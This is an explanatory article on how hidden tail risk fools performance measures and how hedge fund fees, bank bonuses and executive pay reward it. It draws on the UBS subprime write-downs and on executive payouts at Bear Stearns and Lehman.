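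The evaluator sets *ρ* so that an investor without special information would do best to hold the benchmark. For an index that beats cash by 7 percentage points a year with a standard deviation of 15%, *ρ* is about 0.07/0.15², or roughly 3. This method assumes that one fixed attitude to risk describes investors reasonably well and that option prices are consistent with it. If puts cost more than that attitude would justify, selling some raises the expected score. That may be fair, since the seller is well paid for the risk.

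With *ρ* = 3, a month in which the strategy loses 60% contributes 0.4⁻² = 6.25 to the average, while an ordinary month contributes about 0.99. When calculated with the true odds, the losing strategy's score is about −25% a year, a much worse result than its Sharpe ratio of −0.06, and the sound strategy's is 3.4%. But in a window without a crash, the losing strategy scores 5.8% and again ranks first.

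The name "manipulation-proof" is accurate only for the average score over all possible outcomes. A manager who sells crash insurance at a fair price lowers that average but may still raise her chance of a good score over three years. The measure uses only recorded returns, so it does not penalize a loss that has not happened.

### How much a clean record can rule out

A better formula cannot recover information that the returns don't contain. With a monthly crash probability of *p*, the chance of *n* clean months is (1 − *p*)^*n*, as before. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

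*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 36 months the bound is 8.0%. The rule of three mentioned earlier approximates this formula. Any crash probability below the bound would produce a clean record more than 5% of the time, so the investor cannot reject it at the 5% level.

The table below applies the bound to expected shortfall. It assumes the investor knows that a crash would cost 60%. An estimate from the clean returns alone would be close to 1.6% in every row.

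| Months without a crash | Upper bound on monthly crash probability | Monthly 95% expected shortfall at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 60% |
| 36 | 8.0% | 60% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 58% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 30% |
| 360 | 0.8% | 11% |

In the first two rows, the crash probability could be above 5%, and then the worst 5% of months would all be crashes. Replacing VaR with expected shortfall therefore does not help an evaluator who estimates both from the same clean data.

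Collecting returns more often does not help with this either. Three years contain about 756 trading days, which lowers the bound to 0.4% a day, but over the 21 trading days of a typical month that again adds up to 8%. Daily data give a much better estimate of the standard deviation, but they still cover only three years.

*A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) describes a test of a manager's skill that allows for a crash that hasn't happened yet. The test subtracts the risk-free rate and the part of the return that comes from moving with the market, then compounds what is left. If the manager has no skill, the expected final value of $1 is at most $1. Since the value can't fall below zero, the chance of ending with $20 or more is at most 5%. A fund therefore has to grow twentyfold, after those adjustments, to pass at the 5% level.

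The test has to be strict because a manager without skill can take a series of fair bets that turn $1 into $20 one time in twenty and leave her with nothing otherwise. Foster and colleagues also describe a hypothetical fund that holds the S&P 500 and adds 2% every six months by taking a roughly 2% risk of bankruptcy. The usual t-test gives its alpha a t-statistic of 17, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of skill. Their test gives a p-value of 0.14, meaning that a manager without skill could have produced such growth up to 14% of the time. A smoother version of the fund, with about 4% a year of false alpha, has a p-value of 0.37 after 25 years without a crash.

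In the running example, passing would take about fifty years. Real skill may also take a long time to show, but the paper describes a more powerful version of the test that applies borrowing to the returns and insures against losing everything. For shares in Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway from late 1976 to 2010, that version lowered the p-value from 0.013 to about 0.001. If Berkshire was the best of 500 candidates, the corrected p-value would be 0.475.

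### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The Berkshire correction deals with luck in the search for a good strategy. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) adapted the idea to the Sharpe ratio because analysts can now test millions of strategies on past data and report only the best. Their measure is a probability, calculated by comparing a strategy's Sharpe ratio with the best ratio expected from luck alone and adjusting for returns that do not follow a bell curve.

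*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) sets out the formula as

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ{ (*S* − *S*₀) × √(*T* − 1) / √[1 − *sS* + (*k* − 1)*S*²/4] }.

*S* is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, *T* is the number of periods, and Φ converts a standard score into a probability on the bell curve. The letters *s* and *k* stand for skewness, which measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis, which measures how prone they are to extreme values. A bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. The hurdle *S*₀ depends on the number of independent strategies tried, *N*:

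*S*₀ = √*V* × [0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))],

where *e* is about 2.718 and *V* = (1 + *S*²/2)/(*T* − 1) is the variance of the estimated Sharpe ratio. With a single strategy, the hurdle is zero.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* reports a daily Sharpe ratio hurdle of 0.26 for one strategy, or about 4.1 annualized, based on 545 trials and 139 days of test data. None of the tested portfolios came close to it.

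For the losing strategy after 36 months without a crash, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.997 if the evaluator tested no other strategies and 0.60 if the strategy was the best of a hundred tested. An evaluator who requires 0.95 would reject it in the second case, so the correction offers some protection when choosing the best performer of many. But the strategy has a 30% chance of going ten years without a crash, and it would then score 0.995 even as the best of a hundred.

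The adjustment for skewness and kurtosis doesn't prevent this, because the evaluator estimates both from the same crash-free returns. In the example they would be about 0 and 3, as they would be for a safe fund. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026), for instance, tests the best of 901 versions of a strategy that trades PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares, and calculates the deflated ratio after removing the COVID-19 period from the data. The score is only 0.423, so the strategy fails anyway. The adjustment for non-normal returns is tiny, but that is little evidence of how the strategy behaves in a crisis, because the calculation left out the most obvious one.

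The evaluator also needs an accurate count of the strategies tried, including those that other people abandoned. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) notes that the standard adjustment does not cover serial correlation, a link between one period's return and the next. Funds that smooth their estimates of asset values have serially correlated returns. López de Prado and colleagues have since derived an approximation that allows for this correlation, which should help with smoothing but not with a record that contains no crash.

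### Skewness, longer histories and stress tests

Skewness is a natural warning sign, since small gains and rare large losses make returns lopsided to the left. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. The losing strategy has a skewness of about −9.5 under the true odds, but close to zero in a window without a crash. A single crash in 36 months would take the measured skewness to about −5.7, but the investor would already have lost the money.

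Real option sellers may give some earlier warning because they take moderate losses in moderate market falls. In the example from *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, the payoff with the highest Sharpe ratio has a monthly skewness of −0.59, compared with 0.13 for the index. But a skewness estimate from 36 months of returns has a standard error of about 0.4, so an investor could easily miss the difference. Negative skewness is a good reason to investigate a strategy, but three years without it is only weak evidence that the strategy is safe.

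Longer histories of similar assets can help more. Capital Decimation Partners' record began in 1992, but anyone could look up how far the S&P 500 fell in October 1987 and calculate what the same puts would have cost their seller. An investor who cannot see a fund's positions can compare its returns with those of a put-selling rule, as Jurek and Stafford did, and calculate how that rule would have performed in earlier crashes. Adding more funds to the sample helps less, because funds that have all sold puts on the same index are likely to crash together.

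Historical data can also mislead when an important event is missing from it. Goetzmann and colleagues describe a market that closes permanently after a large enough loss, so its returns look excellent for as long as it exists. Economists call the general problem a peso problem, after the Mexican peso. In the early 1970s, traders priced the peso for a devaluation that did not come until 1976, so the prices looked wrong for years.

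A stress test avoids some of this by starting from a fund's positions instead of its past returns. The tester chooses a scenario, such as a 20% fall in the market with a jump in volatility, and works out what each position would be worth. LJM's own stress tests projected losses several times larger than the worst day in its record.

The result is useful even though it shows only how large a loss could be, not how likely it is. An investor who learned that the losing strategy could drop 60% in a month could work out that it breaks even only if crashes come no more than about once in ten years. She could then use the history of similar assets to judge whether crashes are plausibly that rare.

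A stress test depends on choosing the right scenario and taking it seriously. Dynamic Alpha's managers had identified the scenario that ruined their fund, but thought it highly unlikely. The tester also has to know how the manager will trade as prices move. A test that assumed Capital Decimation Partners II held a fixed number of shares would not show that the fund bought more as the price fell.

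## How bonuses and performance fees reward hidden tail risk

The losing strategy in the running example costs investors about 0.1% a month on average, yet its manager can expect to do well. Most pay contracts in finance give managers a share of the gains, calculated at least once a year, and don't require them to pay anything back after a loss.

### A share of the gains and none of the losses

Hedge funds traditionally charge "two and twenty", meaning 2% a year of the money they manage plus 20% of any gains above a benchmark. If *r* is the fund's return for the year and *h* is the benchmark, the fee on each dollar is

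fee = 0.02 + 0.20 × max(*r* − *h*, 0).

The second term, the incentive fee, can't fall below zero, so the manager has limited liability. She shares in gains but bears none of her investors' losses. In effect, the investors have given her a call option on the fund. A trader's yearly bonus works similarly. A trader who loses a large sum for the bank normally forfeits the bonus and perhaps the job, but doesn't have to cover the loss.

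The table below applies this to the two strategies from the running example, for a $100 million fund over one year. It leaves out the 2% fee and sets the benchmark at zero.

| Expected result over one year | Losing strategy | Sound strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' gain or loss before fees | −$1.25 million | +$3.7 million |
| Manager's pay if she gets 20% of gains only | +$1.1 million | +$0.8 million |
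| Manager's pay if she shares 20% of gains and losses | −$0.25 million | +$0.7 million |

Under the usual contract, the losing strategy pays its manager about 40% more than the sound one, although it leaves investors almost $5 million worse off. In about one year out of nine, a crash occurs, and the manager misses the incentive fee while investors lose around $60 million.

She might still choose the sound strategy if she expected a crash to end her career. Suppose a crash would do so, the fund stays at $100 million, and she also collects the 2% fee. The losing strategy then pays her more in expectation over one or two years, but the sound strategy pays more over three years or longer, because a crash would cost her all her future fixed fees. She has less reason to avoid the losing strategy if a good record brings in new money, or if she can open another fund after the crash.

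### Oz's hedge fund

In Foster and Young's example, Oz, a manager with no skill, opens a hedge fund with $100 million and promises to beat one-year government bonds by 10% a year. He plans to run the fund for five years and charges a 2% management fee and a 20% performance fee.

On the first business day of the year, Oz sells binary calls, options that pay a fixed sum if a certain event happens and nothing otherwise. The event could be the S&P 500 rising by more than some large amount by the end of the year, chosen so that the market puts the probability at 10%. Each call pays $1 million, so a fair price is $100,000.

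Oz does not borrow. He puts the investors' $100 million and the proceeds from the calls into Treasury bills yielding 4%, and sells only as many calls as this money can cover. If *c* is the number of calls and the amounts are in millions of dollars, then

*c* = 100 + 0.1*c*,

which gives about 111 calls.

The event has a 90% chance of not happening. If it doesn't happen, the fund's $111.1 million grows to about $115.5 million, and Oz reports a return of 15.5%. His fee is 2% plus a fifth of the 11.5 points above the Treasury bill rate, or 4.3% in total, which leaves investors with a gain of 11.2%. If the event does happen, Oz pays out $111 million and about $4.5 million remains. He closes the fund and can open another under a new name.

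Oz has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of five good years in a row. If that happens, his investors have about $170 million, he has collected about $27 million, and nobody has any reason to suspect him. Averaged over all outcomes, Oz collects more than $19 million in five years and his investors end up with roughly $102 million, compared with $122 million if they had bought the Treasury bills themselves.

Oz sells the calls at a fair price and doesn't need to misreport any returns. He deceives by presenting the premiums as skill. Foster and Young doubt that any manager uses a scheme this transparent, but they think some probably use more sophisticated versions, and they mention put selling of the kind Lo described.

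### Imitating any record

The example is a special case of a theorem. Let *x*ₜ be the factor by which a fund beats its benchmark in year *t*, so that *x*ₜ = 1.03 means 3% better. Foster and Young prove that a manager without skill can produce any series of excess returns *x*₁, ..., *x*_T, where each factor is at least 1, with probability

1 / (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × ... × *x*_T).

The proof generalises what Oz did. Suppose the manager has *w* dollars and wants to beat the benchmark by a factor *x* this year. Leaving interest aside, he sells calls that each pay $1 with probability 1 − 1/*x*, at their fair price of 1 − 1/*x* dollars. With the proceeds added to the fund, the number of calls he can cover is

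*c* = *w* + *c*(1 − 1/*x*), so *c* = *xw*.

If the calls expire worthless, which happens with probability 1/*x*, the manager keeps the *xw* dollars and hits his target exactly. Otherwise he owes *xw* dollars, which empties the fund. He repeats this each year with the next target, so his probability of hitting every target is the product of the yearly probabilities. The theorem also covers benchmarks that fluctuate, such as a stock index.

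An unskilled manager cannot do better than this, for the same reason that their chance of passing the twentyfold test in the previous section is at most 5%.

Modest targets are easy to imitate for a long time, as Foster and Young's figures show.

| Excess return imitated, per year | Chance of surviving 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
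| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

The second part of the theorem concerns fees. Suppose a skilled manager beats the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years and earns total fees of *M*. An imitator who starts with the same amount of money earns at least 0.74*M* on average, even though he adds nothing to his investors' wealth. As a share of their funds' expected value before fees, his fees are at least as high as hers. This holds for any fee percentages, as long as the contract never requires the manager to pay the investors. Daily reporting would not prevent this, since he can imitate her daily returns with the same overall chance of success.

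The proof assumes that the manager can sell options at a fair price and that investors see only his returns. It shows that the trick is possible but doesn't measure how many managers use it. Skilled managers could also use it to pad the returns they earn through skill. Foster and Young conclude that deferring pay, making managers invest their own money, and charging penalties all fail to separate skilled managers from imitators.

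They compare the result to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, where buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"). Setting up a hedge fund costs little compared with the possible fees, so imitators have good reason to enter. Investors who cannot tell imitators from skilled managers may eventually lose confidence in both.

### Why the gamble takes the form of a rare loss

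The incentive fee alone does not explain why managers would choose rare large losses over other gambles. Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund can choose between two fair bets. The first has a 90% chance of gaining 11.1% and a 10% chance of losing everything. The second has a 10% chance of multiplying the money tenfold and a 90% chance of losing everything. The expected incentive fee is $2 million for the first bet and $18 million for the second, so a manager who cared only about this year's fee would choose the second.

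*Gambling for Dollars* (Bernhardt and Nosal, 2013) models managers who need investors to fund them again every period. Each manager knows her own ability, but investors know only her past returns. She can choose almost any distribution of returns, as long as its average does not exceed her ability and her possible losses are limited. In the equilibrium that Bernhardt and Nosal single out, investors set a cutoff and fund only managers whose returns reach it.

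Able managers reach the cutoff without gambling. A less able manager does best by maximizing her chance of reaching it, which means aiming for exactly the cutoff and accepting a disastrous loss whenever she misses. Missing by less wouldn't help her, because investors would still leave. Suppose her ability would turn $1 into $1.00 on average, the cutoff is $1.05, and she can lose everything. She can then reach the cutoff about 95% of the time, but she loses the whole investment the other 5% of the time.

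If managers behave like this, many returns should fall just above the cutoff, few just below it, and an unusual number far below it. Bernhardt and Nosal point to studies in which hedge funds reported small gains far more often than small losses. Those studies attributed the gap to false reporting by about 10% of funds, but Bernhardt and Nosal argue that legal gambles could account for much of it. The pattern of returns alone cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict unusually few small losses.

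### Rajan's argument in 2005

In August 2005, central bankers met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to review Alan Greenspan's years as chairman of the Federal Reserve. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argued there that changes in pay had made the financial system more fragile.

Rajan started with the bankers of the 1950s and 1960s, who earned largely fixed salaries in a market where regulation limited competition. They had little to gain from risky loans, and they feared that depositors who heard of bad lending might all withdraw their money at once. Investment managers had since taken over much of the banks' role. Their pay depended on returns, to give them an incentive to find good investments, and on how much money they managed. Because good returns brought in more money than poor returns drove out, Rajan concluded that a manager's pay rose strongly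 with success and fell only mildly with failure.

He also worried that comparing managers with their peers encourages them both to take concealed tail risk and to herd (hold what their rivals hold). In a boom, the two habits reinforce each other. Managers can bet that prices won't suddenly collapse, and even sell guarantees against a collapse, knowing that their rivals would suffer too.

Low interest rates can make this worse. When safe investments earn little, a manager paid a share of returns has more reason to look for extra return elsewhere. In another speech, on the IMF website (2015), Rajan adds that borrowing is also cheap at such times, so managers can raise returns further with leverage.

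One reason Rajan gave for why investors do not write better contracts is that a fund's existing investors benefit when high short-term returns attract new money, which spreads the fund's costs over more people. They therefore have little reason to discourage managers from pursuing such returns, even if the constant movement of money between funds does society little good. Investors also find it hard to punish a manager who copies other managers and suffers disastrous losses along with them, since she can blame the general collapse and find a job at another fund.

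Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, replied the same day in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He argued that most managers work for institutions that expect to be in business for a long time and have reputations to protect. He expected these employers, along with sophisticated investors, to insist on sensible pay. He also thought that firms would easily evade rules on pay, and that the rules could backfire. He cited a 1993 change in American tax law that had pushed companies towards paying executives in stock options, which some people blamed for corporate scandals later in the decade.

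The restraint Kohn describes is real, but it did not work at Structured Alpha. Allianz had a valuable name to protect, yet the managers' pay gave them a reason to skimp on hedges. This one case shows that a long-lived employer can fail to notice or correct a contract that works against it, though not that employers usually get pay wrong.

Kohn also rejected what he called Rajan's "nostalgia" for a system dominated by banks. He noted that Japan, which had kept one, had suffered the worst financial strains of any industrial economy in the previous fifteen years. Another objection in the discussion was that older bank pay had been worse because it was tied to loan growth. This objection is serious because a loan resembles a put that the bank has sold. A banker who earns a bonus for new lending is paid at once, while the defaults may come years later. Rajan's contrast with the past holds only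 for bankers on fixed salaries. However, his argument about how modern managers behave does not require the old system to have been better, and he wrote in the full paper that he was not suggesting a return to it.

### Inflows and high-water marks

New money greatly increases what a manager can earn from a crash-free window. In the first section's example, a fund grew from $100 million to $120 million in three years, and investors then added $400 million. The 2% fee alone would rise from $2.4 million a year to $10.4 million. Even a manager whose contract made her share equally in gains and losses would have some reason to gamble, because a good result attracts more money than a bad one drives away.

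Most hedge fund contracts include a high-water mark, which is meant to stop managers from charging twice for the same gains. After a loss, the manager earns no further incentive fee until the investor's holding rises above its previous peak. The investor does not get back fees already paid, but the fee-free recovery is a kind of credit. Structured Alpha had a similar rule.

Suppose two funds both end a two-year period where they began. The first lost money and then recovered, so it charged no incentive fee. The second gained and then lost, so it charged a fee on the first year's gain, and its investors now hold a credit against future fees. If they leave or the fund closes, they lose the credit and the manager keeps the fee.

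High-water marks also give managers a reason to close their funds after a large loss. A fund that has lost 60% must gain 150% to get back to its peak. At 0.5% a month, the manager in the running example would work for about fifteen years before earning another incentive fee. If she can find investors for a new fund, she can charge incentive fees on its gains right away.

### What investors have actually paid

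Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2020), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, studied fees at 5,917 hedge funds between 1995 and 2016. The funds' contracts set an average incentive fee of 19.0% of profits, weighted by fund size. But over the whole period, the funds charged $113.3 billion in incentive fees, or 49.6% of their combined $228.2 billion in profits after management fees. Including management fees, managers took 64 cents of every dollar the funds earned above a risk-free rate.

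Investors would have paid about $43 billion in incentive fees under a contract that refunded fees on losses at the same rate as it charged them on gains. The table shows what accounts for the difference between that amount and the fees they actually paid.

| Source of incentive fees as a share of total profits | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fees on profits that investors kept | | 19.1% |
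| Losses that did not reduce the fees on other profits | +15.3 points | 34.5% |
| Fees on gains later lost, where investors withdrew before recovering | +8.4 points | 42.9% |
| Fees on gains later lost, where the fund closed before recovering | +5.4 points | 48.3% |
| Fees on gains later lost, where investors were still waiting in 2016 | +1.4 points | 49.6% |

The largest item would exist even if every manager were honest and open about risk. If an investor puts the same amount into two funds, and one gains 20% while the other loses 20%, the investor makes nothing but still owes the first manager a fee. In 2008 the funds lost $147.1 billion before fees, yet investors paid $4.4 billion in incentive fees to the managers who had made money.

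That year's losses turned the funds' combined earnings since 1995, after management fees, into a loss of about $1.3 billion. By then, managers had collected nearly $52 billion in incentive fees. Returns recovered from 2009, but many investors had already left or seen their funds close. Funds at least 10% below their high-water mark closed at a rate of 7% to 9% a quarter, compared with about 3% or less for funds above it. Investors lost credits worth $49.9 billion through withdrawals and closures, although they would probably never have used all of them, because many of the failed funds would have kept performing poorly.

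Chasing returns did not help investors either. They tended to add money after good quarters and withdraw it after bad ones, but funds performed slightly better after outflows than after inflows.

For individual funds, fees were only weakly related to long-term results. Funds that lost money over their whole lives still collected incentive fees averaging 0.79% of assets a year. Profitable funds collected 0.74% of assets a year more than their lifetime profits justified.

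Ben-David and colleagues estimated the fees from reported returns and contract terms, and did not adjust for the risk the funds took. Their study measures how much managers can keep when gains come before losses, but not how many of them had hidden a tail risk, since many of the losses were probably ordinary bad luck.

### Which funds raise their risk, and when

If pay affects how much risk managers take, they should change their risk when their chance of earning a fee changes. Gadgil and Andrews (2024) tested this at the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research in *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*. They used confidential filings that regulators require from large hedge funds, covering 10,274 fund-years from 2013 to 2022. For each fund, they compared the standard deviation of monthly returns in the first and second halves of the year, and checked whether the change depended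 on how the fund stood at the end of June. They allowed for the fact that unusually high or low volatility tends to return to normal.

The worst fifth of funds at midyear raised their monthly standard deviation by about 0.4 percentage points more than funds in the middle of the ranking. The best fifth raised theirs by about 0.2 points more. Funds below their high-water marks raised theirs by about 0.1 points more than funds above them. These changes are modest relative to the average monthly standard deviation of about 4%.

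The worst performers had reason to fear losing investors, and they raised risk more when investors could withdraw within a month or when five investors owned most of the fund. They also increased their leverage. Funds that borrowed generally responded less to poor performance, perhaps because lenders monitored or restricted them. The best performers may have felt secure enough after a good first half to try for even larger gains.

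The pattern varied by year. In 2022, the change in monthly standard deviation was about 1.5 points higher for the worst fifth of funds than for the middle funds, and about 0.5 points lower for the best fifth. In 2015, neither group differed clearly from the middle funds.

Brown, Goetzmann and Park (2001) had earlier found that strong funds reduced their risk and weak ones hardly changed theirs, and concluded that concern for reputation restrained managers. Gadgil and Andrews suggest that the difference may come from the data. The earlier study used a commercial database of mostly smaller funds, which chose whether to report and could smooth or withhold bad returns. The regulatory filings are better in this respect, but they cover large, established funds in a different period, so each finding could be right for the funds in its sample.

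The results support the view that managers respond to their pay, but they are only indirect evidence about hidden tail risk because they rely on standard deviation, which misses it. Suppose a manager reacts to a bad first half by replacing some of her shares with cash and selling puts with strike prices far below the market. If no crash comes by December, her returns will probably look steadier, and researchers using this method would conclude that she had reduced her risk.

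## Banks before 2008 and how far pay explains their losses

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion on American mortgage securities and related debts in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. (A write-down is a cut in an asset's recorded value.) About half of this came from holdings that earned a very thin margin and looked almost riskless, much like the investments with concealed tail risks that Rajan had warned about in 2005. The case is also unusually well documented. UBS published a summary of its internal investigation for shareholders in April 2008, and its supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, published a further account, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), that September.

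### Super senior tranches

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit records. Before the crisis, banks pooled thousands of them and sold claims on the repayments, known as asset-backed securities. They divided each pool into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the higher ones lose money only after those below them have lost everything. Banks then bought tranches from many pools, combined them, and sliced the result again to create a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). The safest slice of a CDO is the super senior tranche, which ranks above other tranches rated AAA, the top credit rating.

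A hypothetical CDO shows where the tail risk comes from. Suppose it holds middle tranches from a hundred mortgage pools. Each tranche starts to lose money when its pool has lost 10% and is worthless when the pool has lost 13%. The super senior tranche is the top 60% of the CDO, so the other 40% has to be wiped out before it loses anything. If pools failed one at a time, forty would have to lose 13% or more for that to happen, but a national fall in house prices hits all the pools together.

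| Loss on every mortgage pool | Loss on the whole CDO | Loss on the super senior tranche |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 11% | 33% | 0% |
| 12% | 67% | 44% |
| 13% | 100% | 100% |

The holder is in a similar position to someone who has sold a far out-of-the-money put on the American housing market. She collects a little extra interest for years, until a rise of two percentage points in mortgage losses ruins her.

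The Swiss Federal Banking Commission noted that an AAA rating on such a tranche therefore meant something different from an AAA rating on a government or company bond. Neither UBS nor the rating agencies had allowed for this. The bank's internal auditors raised the point with a senior risk committee while analysing losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, UBS's in-house hedge fund business. The committee asked whether the investment bank was carrying similar risks, but it got an answer only after the crisis had begun.

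### How UBS made money from them

UBS's CDO desk assembled CDOs and sold most of the tranches to investors. Few investors wanted the super senior tranches because they paid so little interest, so the desk kept them and bought more from other banks. By the time the crisis started, UBS held about $50 billion of super senior tranches. Merrill Lynch and Citigroup also kept the super senior tranches of their own CDOs.

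The holdings were profitable only because UBS could borrow very cheaply. The bank had an AA+ credit rating, and until the summer of 2007 it lent to all its businesses internally on the same favourable terms, regardless of what they bought or how hard it would be to sell. The desk was running a carry trade with a margin so thin that it was worth doing only on a huge scale. UBS set no hard limits on the size of its balance sheet until mid-2007.

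At a hypothetical margin of 0.1% a year after all costs, $50 billion of super senior tranches would have earned $50 million a year. The Commission put the write-downs on UBS's super senior holdings at about $21.7 billion, which is more than 400 years of that income.

UBS also recorded much of the income early. In a simplified case, a desk buys a tranche, pays for a hedge, and expects to earn $2 million a year for seven years. If the bank's accounts treat the position as hedged, the desk can report most of the $14 million on the first day. The traders then receive a bonus on seven years of expected profit, and the tranche's later performance doesn't affect that bonus.

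### Why the risk reports showed so little

UBS hedged its super senior tranches in two ways. It paid specialist bond insurers to cover whole tranches, but did not take into account that the same insurers had covered many other CDOs and so would become less able to pay just as the tranches lost value. The cheaper method, which the bank called AMPS trades, covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. According to Euromoney's *Editors letter*, UBS looked at five calm years of price history and concluded that a position protected against a 2% loss could count as fully hedged.

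Because a fully hedged position adds nothing to value at risk, UBS's staff treated these holdings as "VaR neutral" and left them out of the main internal risk reports. Senior managers saw only net figures that excluded everything counted as hedged. Yet even if AMPS trades had covered losses of up to 4% on the whole $50 billion, they would have absorbed only $2 billion. Some of the tranches had no hedge. In August 2007, UBS had 173.8 billion Swiss francs of bets on the American mortgage market and 66.1 billion francs of bets against it.

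UBS's stress tests did not help because the bank based them on historical data and rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. LJM's stress tests had shown the danger, but its owner ignored them.

Even UBS's emergency cash reserve ended up in similar assets. The desk that managed it was expected to make a profit of its own. According to Euromoney, the desk had to stop buying Japanese government bonds after the bank lowered its limit on lending to Japan, and bought American asset-backed securities instead. These had high credit ratings, and the desk thought it could sell them within a month. FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes* puts the portfolio at $25 billion to $30 billion, about 95% of it tied to American assets. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission reported write-downs of $1.99 billion on the reserve. Dillon Read Capital Management accounted for a further 22% or so of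 the bank's total write-downs.

### What the two investigations found about bonuses

UBS's general counsel and internal auditors prepared the bank's own report, with help from two law firms and the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. Labour and Capital's blog post *UBS and the pay problem* (2008) reproduces their conclusions on pay, which are blunt for a company writing about itself.

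They concluded that UBS's bonuses did not distinguish alpha, the return from skill, from profits that came from the bank's cheap funding, so a trader could earn a bonus on a margin that existed only because UBS had a good credit rating. Bonuses also took little account of risk. The CDO desk earned fees of roughly 1.25% to 1.5% on CDOs built from middle tranches, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% on safer ones, which gave it a reason to concentrate on the riskier kind. It also had a reason to prefer AMPS trades to full insurance, because they cost less and left more profit.

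UBS measured bonuses against revenue after staff costs, with "no formal account taken of the quality or sustainability of those earnings". Senior employees received part of their pay in deferred shares. Euromoney took the report to mean that bonuses outweighed these shares, but the report's conclusions on pay state only that bonuses for successful senior traders were significant. The investigators found no special pay deals for the people who handled subprime securities. *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008* reports that the bank again listed its pay systems among its mistakes.

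All the evidence suggested to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission that the people who built up UBS's positions trusted its risk controls and thought the bank was well protected. The Commission found no evidence that managers had deliberately harmed the bank or had knowingly taken incalculable risks "for the sole purpose of obtaining a higher bonus". It also did not find that risk controllers had noticed the danger and ignored it.

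Their behaviour in 2007 supports this. Some competitors had begun to cut back on securitization and American housing in the third quarter of 2006. UBS's fixed-income managers noticed the housing market weakening, but in May 2007 they still expected considerable growth in the business. They kept more super senior tranches in the second quarter and considered asking for higher risk limits to hold them. Managers who were cheating and foresaw the collapse would have been unlikely to buy more a few months before it, when that year's bonuses were still unpaid.

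The two findings are compatible because UBS's investigators described what the bank rewarded, while the Commission described what the bank's managers seem to have known and intended. The words "sole purpose" also don't rule out people who wanted a bonus among other things, or who never calculated the risk because nothing in their pay depended on it. The Commission endorsed UBS's list of causes, which included pay, and noted that the bank had not tried to weigh them against each other. We therefore can't tell from either investigation how much of the $42.8 billion would have been lost under better contracts.

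UBS and the Commission both had interests to protect. UBS did not set out to establish individual blame, and the Commission acknowledged that supervisors had also missed the danger. But the Commission still ruled that UBS had violated the legal requirement of proper business conduct, and it described some of the cash payoffs to departing managers as "irritating". In 2010, the economic historian Tobias Straumann came to a similar view of the people involved. According to *Capital punishment for bankers* (Zuberbühler, 2014), he thought UBS's top managers were not gamblers and saw themselves as cautious, but had no sense for hidden risks.

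### How honest people could build the position

UBS's board wanted its investment bank to catch up with the market leaders but was unwilling to take much more risk. Senior managers repeatedly rejected requests for higher risk limits and for approval of leveraged finance deals, which are loans to companies that already have large debts. Super senior tranches generated reported profits and used almost none of the VaR limit. They seemed to offer income without risk, which would have made them close to ideal for any desk under pressure to grow within its limits.

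A conscientious trader who believed the ratings and the risk reports would have bought AAA-rated securities, and so would a cynical one who expected a crash some day but wanted the bonus.

The way UBS approved deals made things worse. Managers approved CDOs one at a time and fairly late in the process, and some requests for approval of AMPS trades came after the desk had acquired the tranches. Nobody had to decide whether UBS should have $50 billion of exposure to American house prices. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought a review of the whole line of business might have led to a cap. Traders who found the risk controllers' checks slow and obstructive also put daily pressure on them, and the controllers tended to do no more than they had to.

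UBS's own mortgage analysts warned investors in a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but they did not expect AAA securities to suffer either.

### What executives took out of Bear Stearns and Lehman

Listed American companies have to disclose what they pay their top executives, but traders' bonuses are mostly private. Much of the research on pay and the crisis is therefore about executives several levels above the traders who bought the securities.

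Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan at a very low price in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy that September. Several commentators argued that pay could not have been to blame because the people in charge had lost fortunes. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, held shares that were worth $931 million at their peak and became worthless. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, lost more than $900 million by the same measure.

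Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, pointed out that this counts only what the executives still held at the end. They used regulatory filings to add up what the top five executives at each firm had taken out from 2000 to 2008, not counting salaries.

| Millions of January 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns, top five | Lehman, top five |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
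| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value of what they still held after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

Shareholders who held their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money. The executives kept every bonus, including those for 2006, when both firms cited record earnings. They usually had to wait five years to sell shares they received as pay, but they had been at their firms so long that they could sell another batch each year. Between 2000 and 2007, the executives whose records are complete sold more shares than they still held in 2008.

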